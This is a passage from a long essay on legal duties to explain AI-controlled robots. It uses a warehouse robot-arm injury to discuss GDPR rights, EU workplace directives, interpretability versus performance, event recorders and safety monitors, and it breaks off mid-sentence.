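*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known warning about misplaced trust. A robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, and navigated badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot offered to lead each person out. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

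Smoke and alarms are unusual, and people may have assumed that the emergency robot was designed for such situations. But *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour without a fire. Participants identified enemies and civilians in briefly shown images, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants changed their answer in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

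Explanations can worsen overreliance on a machine if people take a fluent reason as a sign of competence, or reduce it if the explanation exposes a mistake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the AI's answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze, but made little difference when the maze was easy anyway.

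For the warehouse arm, this favours displaying the detected distance, which the worker can check at a glance, over describing how the detector weighs pixels. But mazes are harmless and leave time to think, and a worker who has seen the arm slow down correctly ten thousand times may stop looking at the screen.

### Automated decisions about the worker

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns how systems treat people over a longer period. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful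 information about the logic involved".

Suppose the software that rates staff by their hand-over times cuts the hours of whoever is slowest, with no manager involved. The worker has been reaching for parcels more cautiously since the accident, so is now the slowest and loses a day's pay a week. Article 22 covers this kind of decision.

In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the system is. The credit company had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The court held that if the company's real assessment led to a different result, it has to explain the difference. The words "actually applied" expressly require that the account given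 to a worker be true, which the duty to communicate a robot's planned actions does not.

The warehouse could meet this duty with a sentence such as "You would have kept your hours if your average hand-over had taken six seconds instead of nine." The worker could then reply that the extra three seconds began the week after the injury.

The company that sold the software might object that its scoring method is a trade secret. The court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. The organisation must instead give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This prevents a company from refusing everything, but the worker may have to rely on an official to check the explanation. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the customer to be able to check it herself, using a year's worth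 of scores the company had calculated in the same way. Those scores could contain other people's data, so they too would first go to the authority or court.

An employer may try to escape Article 22 by having a manager approve each decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's note on the ruling, *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice had already dealt with a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA*. A calculated score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 may therefore still apply if a manager signs whatever list an outside company's software produces, but it probably does not if the manager really reconsiders each case.

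Authorities do enforce these rules at work, but slowly. According to the European Data Protection Board's announcement *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically blocked drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in 2026, and Uber has appealed.

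### What the GDPR offers after the accident

Article 22 is harder to apply to the arm's speed. No human reviewed the choice of speed, and a broken wrist is a significant effect. But the GDPR's recitals describe a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work, and the detector was only estimating how far away a body was. The recital also mentions a person's location and movements, so a lawyer could argue that Article 22 applies, but the argument would probably fail.

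The ordinary right of access in the same Article 15 is more promising. Leesakul and colleagues point out that some of what robots record about employees can be personal data, and that employers have to tell them about it. If the arm stored images in which the worker is identifiable, the worker can ask the warehouse for a copy of them and any linked distance readings without first starting a lawsuit. The warehouse normally has a month to reply and may have to blur colleagues in the images.

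The right of access is also meant to let people check whether data about them are correct. A record that puts the worker two metres away is wrong, and the accompanying image could prove that. The worker should ask quickly, because data protection law discourages the warehouse from keeping footage of its staff longer than necessary.

### The Platform Work Directive and whom it leaves out

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, gives stronger rights to people who work through apps, such as food delivery and taxi apps, including those who are self-employed. They can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or *supports*, so a manager's signature does not remove the right, though it may under the GDPR. They can also ask for a human review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*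 (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone, and that platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all the others missed it. The keywords of Haász's Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), include Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not yet published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

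The injured worker gains nothing from the directive, because an ordinary warehouse employee doesn't work through a platform. If a temporary worker booked through an app takes parcels from the same arm on the next shift, and the app blocks their account over slow hand-overs, the platform owes them an explanation and a human review. A permanent employee with the same hand-over times can claim these only by showing that the warehouse's decision was fully automated.

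Governments could extend the rules to all employees, but in May 2026 Germany was not planning to, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The gap affects many people. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized EU companies said they used AI or software to manage staff. Aloisi and De Stefano also observe that a system can obey data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Explaining to a worker why she has to take 400 parcels an hour does not make the target reasonable. At the end of November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano were waiting for the Commission to propose a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on such systems.

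### Safety information and a say in the choice of robot

An older law, Directive 89/391/EEC, covers every employee, whether or not personal data or a "decision" is involved. It has been the basis of EU workplace safety law since 1989 and requires employers to assess risks, tell workers about the dangers of their own workstation and the measures against them, and train workers when introducing new equipment or technology.

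Under Article 6, employers must consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety, including the choice of equipment. Article 11 also gives workers the right to make proposals and to appeal to the responsible authority if they think the protection is inadequate. The directive requires consultation but gives workers no veto. Its age is an advantage, because it contains no disputed phrase like "self-evolving behaviour" and applies to both frozen and learning controllers.

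Staff could use these rights to ask whether anyone has tested the arm with the warehouse's own jackets, how fast it can move near people, and what changed in the latest software update. The directive doesn't expressly count a new controller version as new technology, but one that changes how the arm moves near people surely affects safety.

The warehouse can tell workers only what the maker has told it or what it has found out itself, so it can't explain a detector that even the maker doesn't understand. It can still run a simple test of the detector with a dummy in a reflective sleeve, and workers' representatives can press for this test. Consultation need not slow a business down. Aloisi and De Stefano mention an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consultation improved job quality and the productivity gains remained.

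The injured worker could therefore use these rights:

| What the worker wants | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Images and readings from that afternoon | GDPR, Article 15 | The warehouse has deleted them, or the worker is not identifiable |
| Reasons for losing hours over a low score | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A manager really made the decision |
| A list of known dangers and precautions | Directive 89/391/EEC, Article 10 | The employer doesn't know them |
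| A say before the next version of the arm | Directive 89/391/EEC, Articles 6 and 11 | The employer must consult but need not agree |

None of them yields a full account of why the detector misread the sleeve.

### Whether explanations shift the blame

Once the worker has an explanation, the maker and the warehouse can argue that the worker knew the danger. If a notice about reflective sleeves hangs beside the arm, or a screen shows the nearest person at two metres, they can ask why the worker kept working. Oversight duties raise the same concern, because the person who is supposed to stop the machine is an obvious person to blame when it doesn't stop.

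Elish (2019) argues that in automated systems the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish calls this operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Uber's programmers had built in the one-second delay before braking, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame, but was the only one to receive a criminal penalty.

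In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues ran experiments asking people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. A company that can point to any mistake by a worker may therefore be blamed less when its machine also errs.

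EU law gives workers some protection. Under Directive 89/391/EEC, workers must look after their own safety as far as possible, in line with their training and instructions, but under Article 5 this does not affect the employer's responsibility. Under the new product liability rules, a warning can't make a defective robot arm safe, although a court may reduce the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was also at fault.

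Courts deciding fault should ask whether the worker could have used the information in time. Nobody can read a screen, notice a wrong distance and pull a hand away in 0.44 seconds, so the display should not count against the worker. The notice about sleeves did leave time to act, but the warehouse chooses the uniforms and could have replaced them. Courts should ask the same question about supervisors. Leesakul and colleagues warn that putting one person in charge of several robots can increase stress and errors, and a supervisor watching six robot arms can't fairly be held responsible for a sudden movement by one of them.

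Keeping workers uninformed would protect them from this argument, but more of them would break their wrists. Information can also shift responsibility to the employer. If a worker sees the arm speed up near someone and files a dated report, the warehouse operator can no longer claim that it didn't know.

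## Whether explainability costs performance

Makers often object that a duty to explain would make their robots worse. Mesinovic's *Explainability and the Law* states the general objection that decision trees are easy to interpret but perform considerably worse than deep neural networks on complex tasks.

The objection combines several claims that need different evidence: readable controllers may perform worse, producing explanations may take too much time and computing, disclosure may reveal trade secrets, and a strict duty might even amount to a ban on neural networks. Even if the maker of the warehouse arm is right that no decision tree can recognise a sleeve, that would not by itself excuse its failure to log its detector's output.

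### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age. Rudin argues that with well-prepared data of this kind, simple models often predict about as well as neural networks. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

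Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, but because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

A newer comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that a readable model performed slightly worse than a black box. The black box scored 0.917, and the readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, scored 0.900. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the black box would order about 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points to a different burden,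 the specialist work needed to build a readable model that is just as accurate. A small robot company might find it harder to pay for that work than to accept a slightly lower score.

Evidence from tables may not carry over to a robot that works from cameras. The variables in a table, such as a person's age, are chosen because they mean something, but a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that engineers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the performance gap may be larger for data with many dimensions. Rudin gives good reason to reject a universal trade-off, but the COMPAS evidence doesn't show that an interpretable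 person detector would work as well as a neural one.

### Readable controllers on simulated robots

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested whether explainability costs performance in control tasks. They trained about 40,000 simple controllers, which were linear formulas, decision trees or very small neural networks, to imitate larger neural networks. The simple controllers almost always matched the originals on classic problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, but on average they performed worse on simulated walking robots and Atari video games.

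The number of inputs made a large difference. Fairly readable controllers solved Pong, with 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, with 180. Solving a task meant passing a set score, and the researchers lowered some of the thresholds for the simulated robots. They measured readability by a program's length and speed, without asking anyone to read it. As in Bastani and colleagues' Pong test, the controllers for the video games received the positions of objects instead of images.

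Engineers may be able to build better readable controllers than imitations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Deep Symbolic Policy, a method that learns short mathematical formulas directly and outperformed seven neural methods on tasks with continuous movements.

A controller can score well even if it moves in a way that matters to people nearby. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree imitates a neural network that balances a pole. The tree can choose only from a fixed set of forces, so it pushes back and forth and the pole keeps swinging within a small range, whereas the network holds the pole still. People might find it unpleasant to take parcels from a robot arm controlled this way, even if it delivered every one.

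In return, engineers get a controller they can repair by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree programs that performed as well as the neural policies they were derived from and that people could edit. If the warehouse arm ran on such a program, an engineer could increase the distance at which it slows down by changing one number.

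### Programs for arms that use cameras

The newest results for camera-guided arms come from systems in which a language model writes the robot's program. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested one such system on 32 simulated tasks, ten times each. The arm had to move an object without disturbing an obstacle such as a mug or a wine bottle. Before each movement, the language model proposed a route as a series of points. A separate check rejected the route if the gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it.

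| System | Completed the task | Left the obstacle in place |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a neural controller | 57.8% | 17.1% |
| π0.5 with a mathematical safety filter | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Program-writing system without the safety checks | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Program-writing system with the safety checks | 81.2% | 91.9% |

The checked system was also tested on a real arm with an older language model, in 20 trials of each of two tasks. It succeeded in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for π0.5, and avoided the obstacles in 82.5 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for π0.5.

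These figures count against the claim that readable structure makes robots perform worse, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had trained π0.5 to avoid obstacles. More training might not help much, though. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which ten times as many collision-free demonstrations reduced collisions by less than three percentage points. Writing the controller as a program wasn't enough by itself either, since without the checks the arm disturbed the obstacle in about two-thirds of runs.

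The system is also only partly readable. A neural network locates the objects, a language model proposes the route, and π0.5-style neural control takes over for the grasp. If the network wrongly placed the worker's sleeve two metres away, the check would approve a route through the worker's wrist. The worker's hand also moves, unlike a wine bottle.

Other researchers have found smaller gains from adding readable parts to neural controllers. *RoboDuo* (2026) adds a program that checks whether π0.5 has finished a step and starts a recovery if it hasn't. This raised average success from 32 per cent to between 39 and 43 per cent. *NS-VLA* (2026) uses an explicit plan to divide each instruction into stages. A real arm using it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for another neural controller.

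The performance that makers want to protect is also less reliable than it may look. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the success rates of published vision-language-action models fall by more than half after small changes in the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position.

Together, the results suggest that a maker can often add readable parts to a robot without hurting its performance, and that doing so sometimes improves it. They don't show that anyone can yet replace the neural networks that interpret the images.

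### Time, computing and secrets

How much an explanation slows a robot depends mostly on when someone needs it. If a robot arm's controller takes a tenth of a second per run, engineers investigating an accident can rerun it with 1,000 different inputs in under two minutes, without slowing the arm during its work.

Recording the inputs takes more storage. A camera that saves two 100-kilobyte images a second would produce about 6.3 terabytes a year if it ran continuously. That fits on one large hard disk, but a maker with a thousand robot arms would need a thousand disks. Keeping only the minute before each sudden stop or collision would take far less space, but it would miss errors that nobody noticed.

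Having to produce an explanation before it moves can slow a robot down. If the arm needs an extra 0.2 seconds to write a sentence about its next movement, it acts on older camera images. Lighting a lamp or showing a number on a screen instead avoids the delay. Readable controllers may save time. Kohler and colleagues used short running time as one sign of readability.

Disclosing trade secrets can cost the company money, but it doesn't affect how well the arm works. Rudin thinks this cost explains much of the resistance to readable models, because a firm that charges for each COMPAS prediction could hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card. A robot maker has a better case for secrecy, since its parameters may represent years of collected data. But it can tell a worker that the detector misjudged a sleeve without revealing those parameters, and authorities and courts can examine more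 sensitive material in confidence.

### Whether a duty to explain would ban neural networks

The claim that the law could demand the impossible has a mathematical version. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates a complex one, $f$. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, written $K(f)$ and known as *Kolmogorov complexity*. If $g$ is simpler than $f$ by more than a small constant $c$, the two must differ somewhere:

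$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an input } x \text{ with } f(x) \neq g(x)$$

To prove this, suppose that $g$ gave the same output as $f$ for every input. The short program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, which contradicts the assumption that $f$ is more complex. Rudin had made a similar argument informally, that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box.

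Rao then considers a law that limits an explanation's complexity to $k$ and its error to $\delta$. Let $\kappa_f(\delta)$ be the complexity of the simplest explanation with an error of at most $\delta$. If $k < \kappa_f(\delta)$, nobody can comply. For example, a rule might require an explanation of the warehouse arm to fit on one page and predict the arm's speed to within 0.1 metres per second for every possible camera image. If the shortest explanation that accurate takes 300 pages, the maker must break the rule or stop using that controller.

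Rao concludes that regulators of sufficiently complex systems can't combine unrestricted capabilities with explanations that people can understand and that have negligible error. They can limit the systems' complexity, accept some error in the explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

This is a useful warning to anyone drafting a law, but the theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, which might be an image of random dots that no camera will ever record. The error may also be too small to matter. An explanation that predicts a speed of 0.9001 metres per second instead of 0.9 has failed to match, but the difference wouldn't matter to a worker. Errors this slight are impossible for a detector that answers only "near" or "far".

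A network with five billion parameters doesn't necessarily have a high Kolmogorov complexity. If it always chose a speed of 0.2 metres per second, one line of code could replace it. No general method can calculate $K(f)$, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which controllers are too complex. The theorem also applies to conventional programs with a million lines, and nobody thinks a duty to explain would ban those.

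Rao shows that an explanation of what a system does near one input can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole system, provided that the system's output doesn't change too abruptly. An explanation can also be much simpler if the real inputs vary in only a few ways. A court that wants to know what a robot did on one afternoon is therefore asking for something much easier to produce than a perfect one-page copy of the controller.

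More importantly, a simple statement can be exactly true without imitating the controller. If ordinary code between the network and the motors reduces every command above 0.25 metres per second to 0.25, then "the controller can't command more than 0.25 metres per second" is true for every image, however complicated the network is. The statement doesn't predict the exact speed, but the limit may be what the worker most wants to know.

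A duty to explain would come close to banning neural networks only if it required the entire controller to be readable by people. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes a compromise in which models handle simple inputs with readable rules and pass hard ones to a black box. A regulator should be careful with such a design in a robot arm, because the readable part might handle 95 per cent of hand-overs while most injuries happened in the other 5 per cent.

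### Judging by results

Some writers would judge a system by whether it works, without requiring an explanation. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) describes this view and argues against it. The view's supporters warn that preferring interpretable systems in medicine is likely to reduce accuracy and may be a "lethal prejudice".

Much of the support for this argument comes from medical history. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons, however, had a persuasive explanation for removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it to stop cancer from returning, and they kept doing it until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Evidence of results served patients better than a plausible theory did. In the warehouse, suppose an opaque detector misses one person in a million and a readable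 one misses ten. A regulator who insisted on the readable detector would have to justify missing nine more people in every million.

Driverless cars offer the best results so far for machines that move among people. Waymo, an American robotaxi company whose cars rely heavily on neural networks, compared its cars' record with that of human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers, adjusted for where the cars drive, was 3.77, so Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total. They had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

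The comparison is imperfect because many human crashes go unreported, so Waymo had to estimate how many were missing, and because the human figures exclude freeways. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles up to 2024. IIHS also warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a much larger fleet. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily.

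These are strong grounds for allowing the cars on the road. They are much weaker evidence on whether explainability reduces performance, because Waymo compared its cars with human drivers and not with cars that are easier to interpret. Judging by results also requires records. Calculating the 82 per cent took data on both crashes and miles, and there are no comparable public data for warehouse arms.

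#### Rare failures

Even 271 million miles are too few to measure the rate of the rarest outcomes reliably. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three fatal crashes over that distance, and chance could easily double or halve that number. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

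An average can also hide a weakness. Waymo's cars were in 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The warehouse arm's overall record could similarly hide its trouble with reflective sleeves.

#### Repair

Results can show that something is wrong without showing what to change. In a well-known medical case, a neural network learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the rating to decide whom to send home, some of these patients could have died. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see its rule about asthma and correct it.

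Someone who judges by results can fairly answer that the network predicted deaths correctly and that the mistake was using it for a different decision. But people noticed the danger because a readable model trained on similar data contained the same rule.

People may also refuse to use what they don't understand. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. This argument is weaker for the warehouse arm, because nobody can overrule its movements in time, as a clinician can overrule a diagnosis. The medical case for opacity is weaker for the arm for the same reason. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in medicine, found the case against black boxes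 persuasive for systems that act autonomously, though not for all opaque medical AI.

#### Fairness to the injured

A worker whose wrist was broken by a robot arm wants to know whether it will happen again next week, and the arm's average safety doesn't answer that. The worker knows exactly what the injury took away, even if a safer machine also spares other people who never learn that they were spared. Compensation can make up for part of the loss, but it doesn't show whether the arm will cause the same injury again. A regulator can consistently approve the arm because of its good record and still think that the maker owes an explanation to the few people the arm hurts.

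### Two invented fleets

Suppose a warehouse company is choosing between two fleets of robot arms. The opaque fleet injures two people every year. The explainable fleet injures five in its first year, but its engineers can find and correct faults more easily, so its injuries fall by 20 per cent a year. In year $n$ it injures $5 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}$ people, and its total after $n$ years is $25\,(1 - 0.8^n)$.

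| Year | Opaque, that year | Explainable, that year | Opaque, total | Explainable, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.00 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.05 | 10 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.64 | 12 | 18.4 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.54 | 22 | 22.9 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.43 | 24 | 23.3 |

The explainable fleet injures fewer people per year than the opaque fleet from year six, but its total injuries are lower only from year twelve. If the company replaces its robot arms after ten years, the total never becomes lower. By the end of year five, the explainable fleet has injured about seven more people than the opaque fleet, and many of those people may have left before the yearly rate improves.

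The result is sensitive to every number. If the explainable fleet starts at three injuries a year, it has fewer total injuries from year six. If it starts at five but improves by only 10 per cent a year, it doesn't have fewer total injuries until year 23.

The conclusion that the explainable fleet eventually catches up assumes that the opaque fleet never improves. If the opaque fleet's injuries also fall, by 10 per cent a year, its total can never exceed 20, while the explainable fleet's total approaches 25. The explainable fleet still has fewer injuries per year from year nine, but it never makes up for its early injuries. Nor does it make up for them if the opaque fleet improves at any other rate of 8 per cent a year or more.

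Some improvement in safety seems likely. After an accident, a maker can retrain the detector on more examples of sleeves without finding out why it failed. Explanations prevent deaths or injuries only to the extent that they help engineers find faults faster than testing and retraining alone, and nobody appears to have measured that difference for robots that work beside people.

The explainable fleet's starting figure may also be too high. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the arm with a readable route check hit fewer obstacles from the beginning. A maker could also find many of the early faults by testing the arm on dummies before selling it. If that testing were equivalent to three years' improvement, the explainable fleet would start at 2.56 injuries a year. From year four, its total injuries would be lower than those of an opaque fleet that stayed at two a year.

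## What a workable explainability duty would contain

A law that said only that robots must be explainable would let each maker decide what to disclose, and many would choose whatever was cheapest. Lawmakers can choose among at least six more specific duties. The last requires no explanation, but requires the robot to stay within safe limits and the maker to pay for any injury, whatever the cause.

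| Duty | What the maker delivers, to whom and when | How to check it | How to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable control for safety functions | The rules for slowing and stopping, to the assessor before sale | Trace each safety requirement to the code | Write a readable rule that relies on a learned detector |
| Event record | Inputs, outputs and software version, to investigators and the injured person after an accident | Stage an accident and try to reconstruct it | Record too rarely, or leave out the images |
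| Announcement of movements | A signal to people nearby before the movement | Measure the warning time | Leave a lamp on all day |
| Explanation on request | The reason for one action, to the person who asks, by a deadline | Run the controller again with the stated cause changed | Send a general description of the system |
| Proof of faithfulness | Test results for the explanations, to assessors before sale and courts afterwards | Repeat the tests on dangerous cases the maker didn't choose | Report an average that hides those cases |
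| Monitor and strict liability, with no explanation | Proof of the limits to the assessor before sale, and money to the injured person afterwards | Test the monitor, its sensors and the maker's insurance | Sell through a company with no assets |

Under a requirement for readable control, the warehouse arm could still use a neural network to grasp parcels. But a readable rule such as "if anyone is within 0.8 metres, slow to 0.2 metres per second" would have failed in the accident if it relied on the detector for the distance, so the duty has to cover the source of that measurement as well as the rule.

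An authority can check a limit on behaviour without understanding the controller. *ROVER* (2025) applies this idea to mobile robots, scoring recorded runs of an unreadable controller against rules about how its behaviour may develop over time. In a staged hand-over with a dummy always within reach of the arm, the score could be

$$\rho = \min_t \left(0.25 - v(t)\right)$$

where $v(t)$ is the arm's speed at time $t$. A run that peaks at 0.2 metres per second passes with a margin of 0.05, and one that peaks at 0.9 fails by 0.65.

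Faithfulness is harder to score. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) measured the share of a fraud-detection system's decisions that nobody could explain to a required standard. On the day of an audit, it was 23 per cent overall but 62 per cent in the riskiest category, so a law should require the figure for the riskiest category as well as the overall one. Explanations score higher on Pathak's measure when they are stable and two methods agree on them. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a regulator would still need to change the supposed cause and see whether the robot acts differently.

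### Grades of transparency in IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE has a standard, IEEE 7001-2021, that grades transparency separately for different audiences. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, each audience has five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which covers users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. They summarise the levels for two of these groups, as applied to robots:

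| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the scene around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
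| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of "honest" information that is relevant to the causes of what the system did. This definition would rule out the invented reasons that the wording of the Machinery Regulation seems to allow.

A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so the maker of the robot arm could comply by supplying only a manual. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without giving more detail would be misleading, and they want makers to state the level for each audience. They leave the choice of level to a risk assessment, so a law that relied on the standard would have to set minimum levels itself.

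The highest level may not be the best one to require for a learned controller. In a worked example, Winfield and colleagues give a hospital cleaning robot level 3 for investigators, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By that reasoning, the arm needs level 4, which means logging its reasons. But the maker would have to add a program to write those reasons, and they might be false. The people drafting the standard similarly worried that a system's own interpretation of events could introduce errors. It would be safer to require a log complete enough for someone else to run the controller again.

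### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield later wrote in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that all robots should be "equipped by law" with one.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores one record that identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, one that indexes the stored data, and many that log what the robot did. The logs can include the commanded and actual position of each motor, sensor readings, camera images, sound, and a code for each decision with an optional reason, such as "obstacle detected". Data flow only from the robot to the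 recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's movements. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The suggested defaults are too slow for the warehouse. The recorder would log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera image every ten. The arm took 0.44 seconds to reach the worker, so there is a 22 per cent chance that a motor record fell within that time and about a 4 per cent chance that an image did. Faster recording is feasible. *HumDex* (2026) recorded a humanoid robot's images, joint positions and commands 30 times a second for training, and the robot's learned controller later ran at the same rate. That rate would give about 13 sets of data for the 0.44 seconds.

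The draft also makes nearly every field about the robot's actions optional, so a maker could follow the format while storing little more than the time and a checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data).

Investigators also need to know which controller was running. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that gives each version of a controller a *hash*, a short code computed from its file that changes if the file does. The system also links each version to its predecessor, its training data and the approval to deploy it. Investigators can use a hash to check that they have the right file, but they can't recreate a deleted file from it, so the maker also has to keep the network itself. At two bytes per parameter, a network with five billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

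The recorder's inventors tested it in mock accidents, in which some volunteers played victims and witnesses and others investigated. RoboTIPS (2025), the project's own website, reports that investigators correctly worked out the role of a care robot in 2022 and found the cause of a toy robot's misbehaviour in 2023. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe a third trial, in which a warehouse worker wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. When the frame lost power, he fell and all the recorded values dropped to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the power had failed. They later pointed out that a broken recorder could produce the same readings, and suggested adding a regular signal to show that the robot is on.

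The investigators also found the data hard to read and warned that logs are "potentially misleading" because they record only part of what happened. These trials support requiring a recorder, but they were easier than the warehouse case. The care robot followed a predefined program, and a power cut is much easier to see in a log than a detector's mistake.

### A monitor that overrides the controller

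A monitor is a conventional program that checks the learned controller's commands and overrides them when necessary. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) traces this arrangement to an earlier design called Simplex, in which a highly reliable controller can take over from one that performs better but is less thoroughly verified.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a monitor for robot arms called SARA shield. It repeats these steps in every control cycle:

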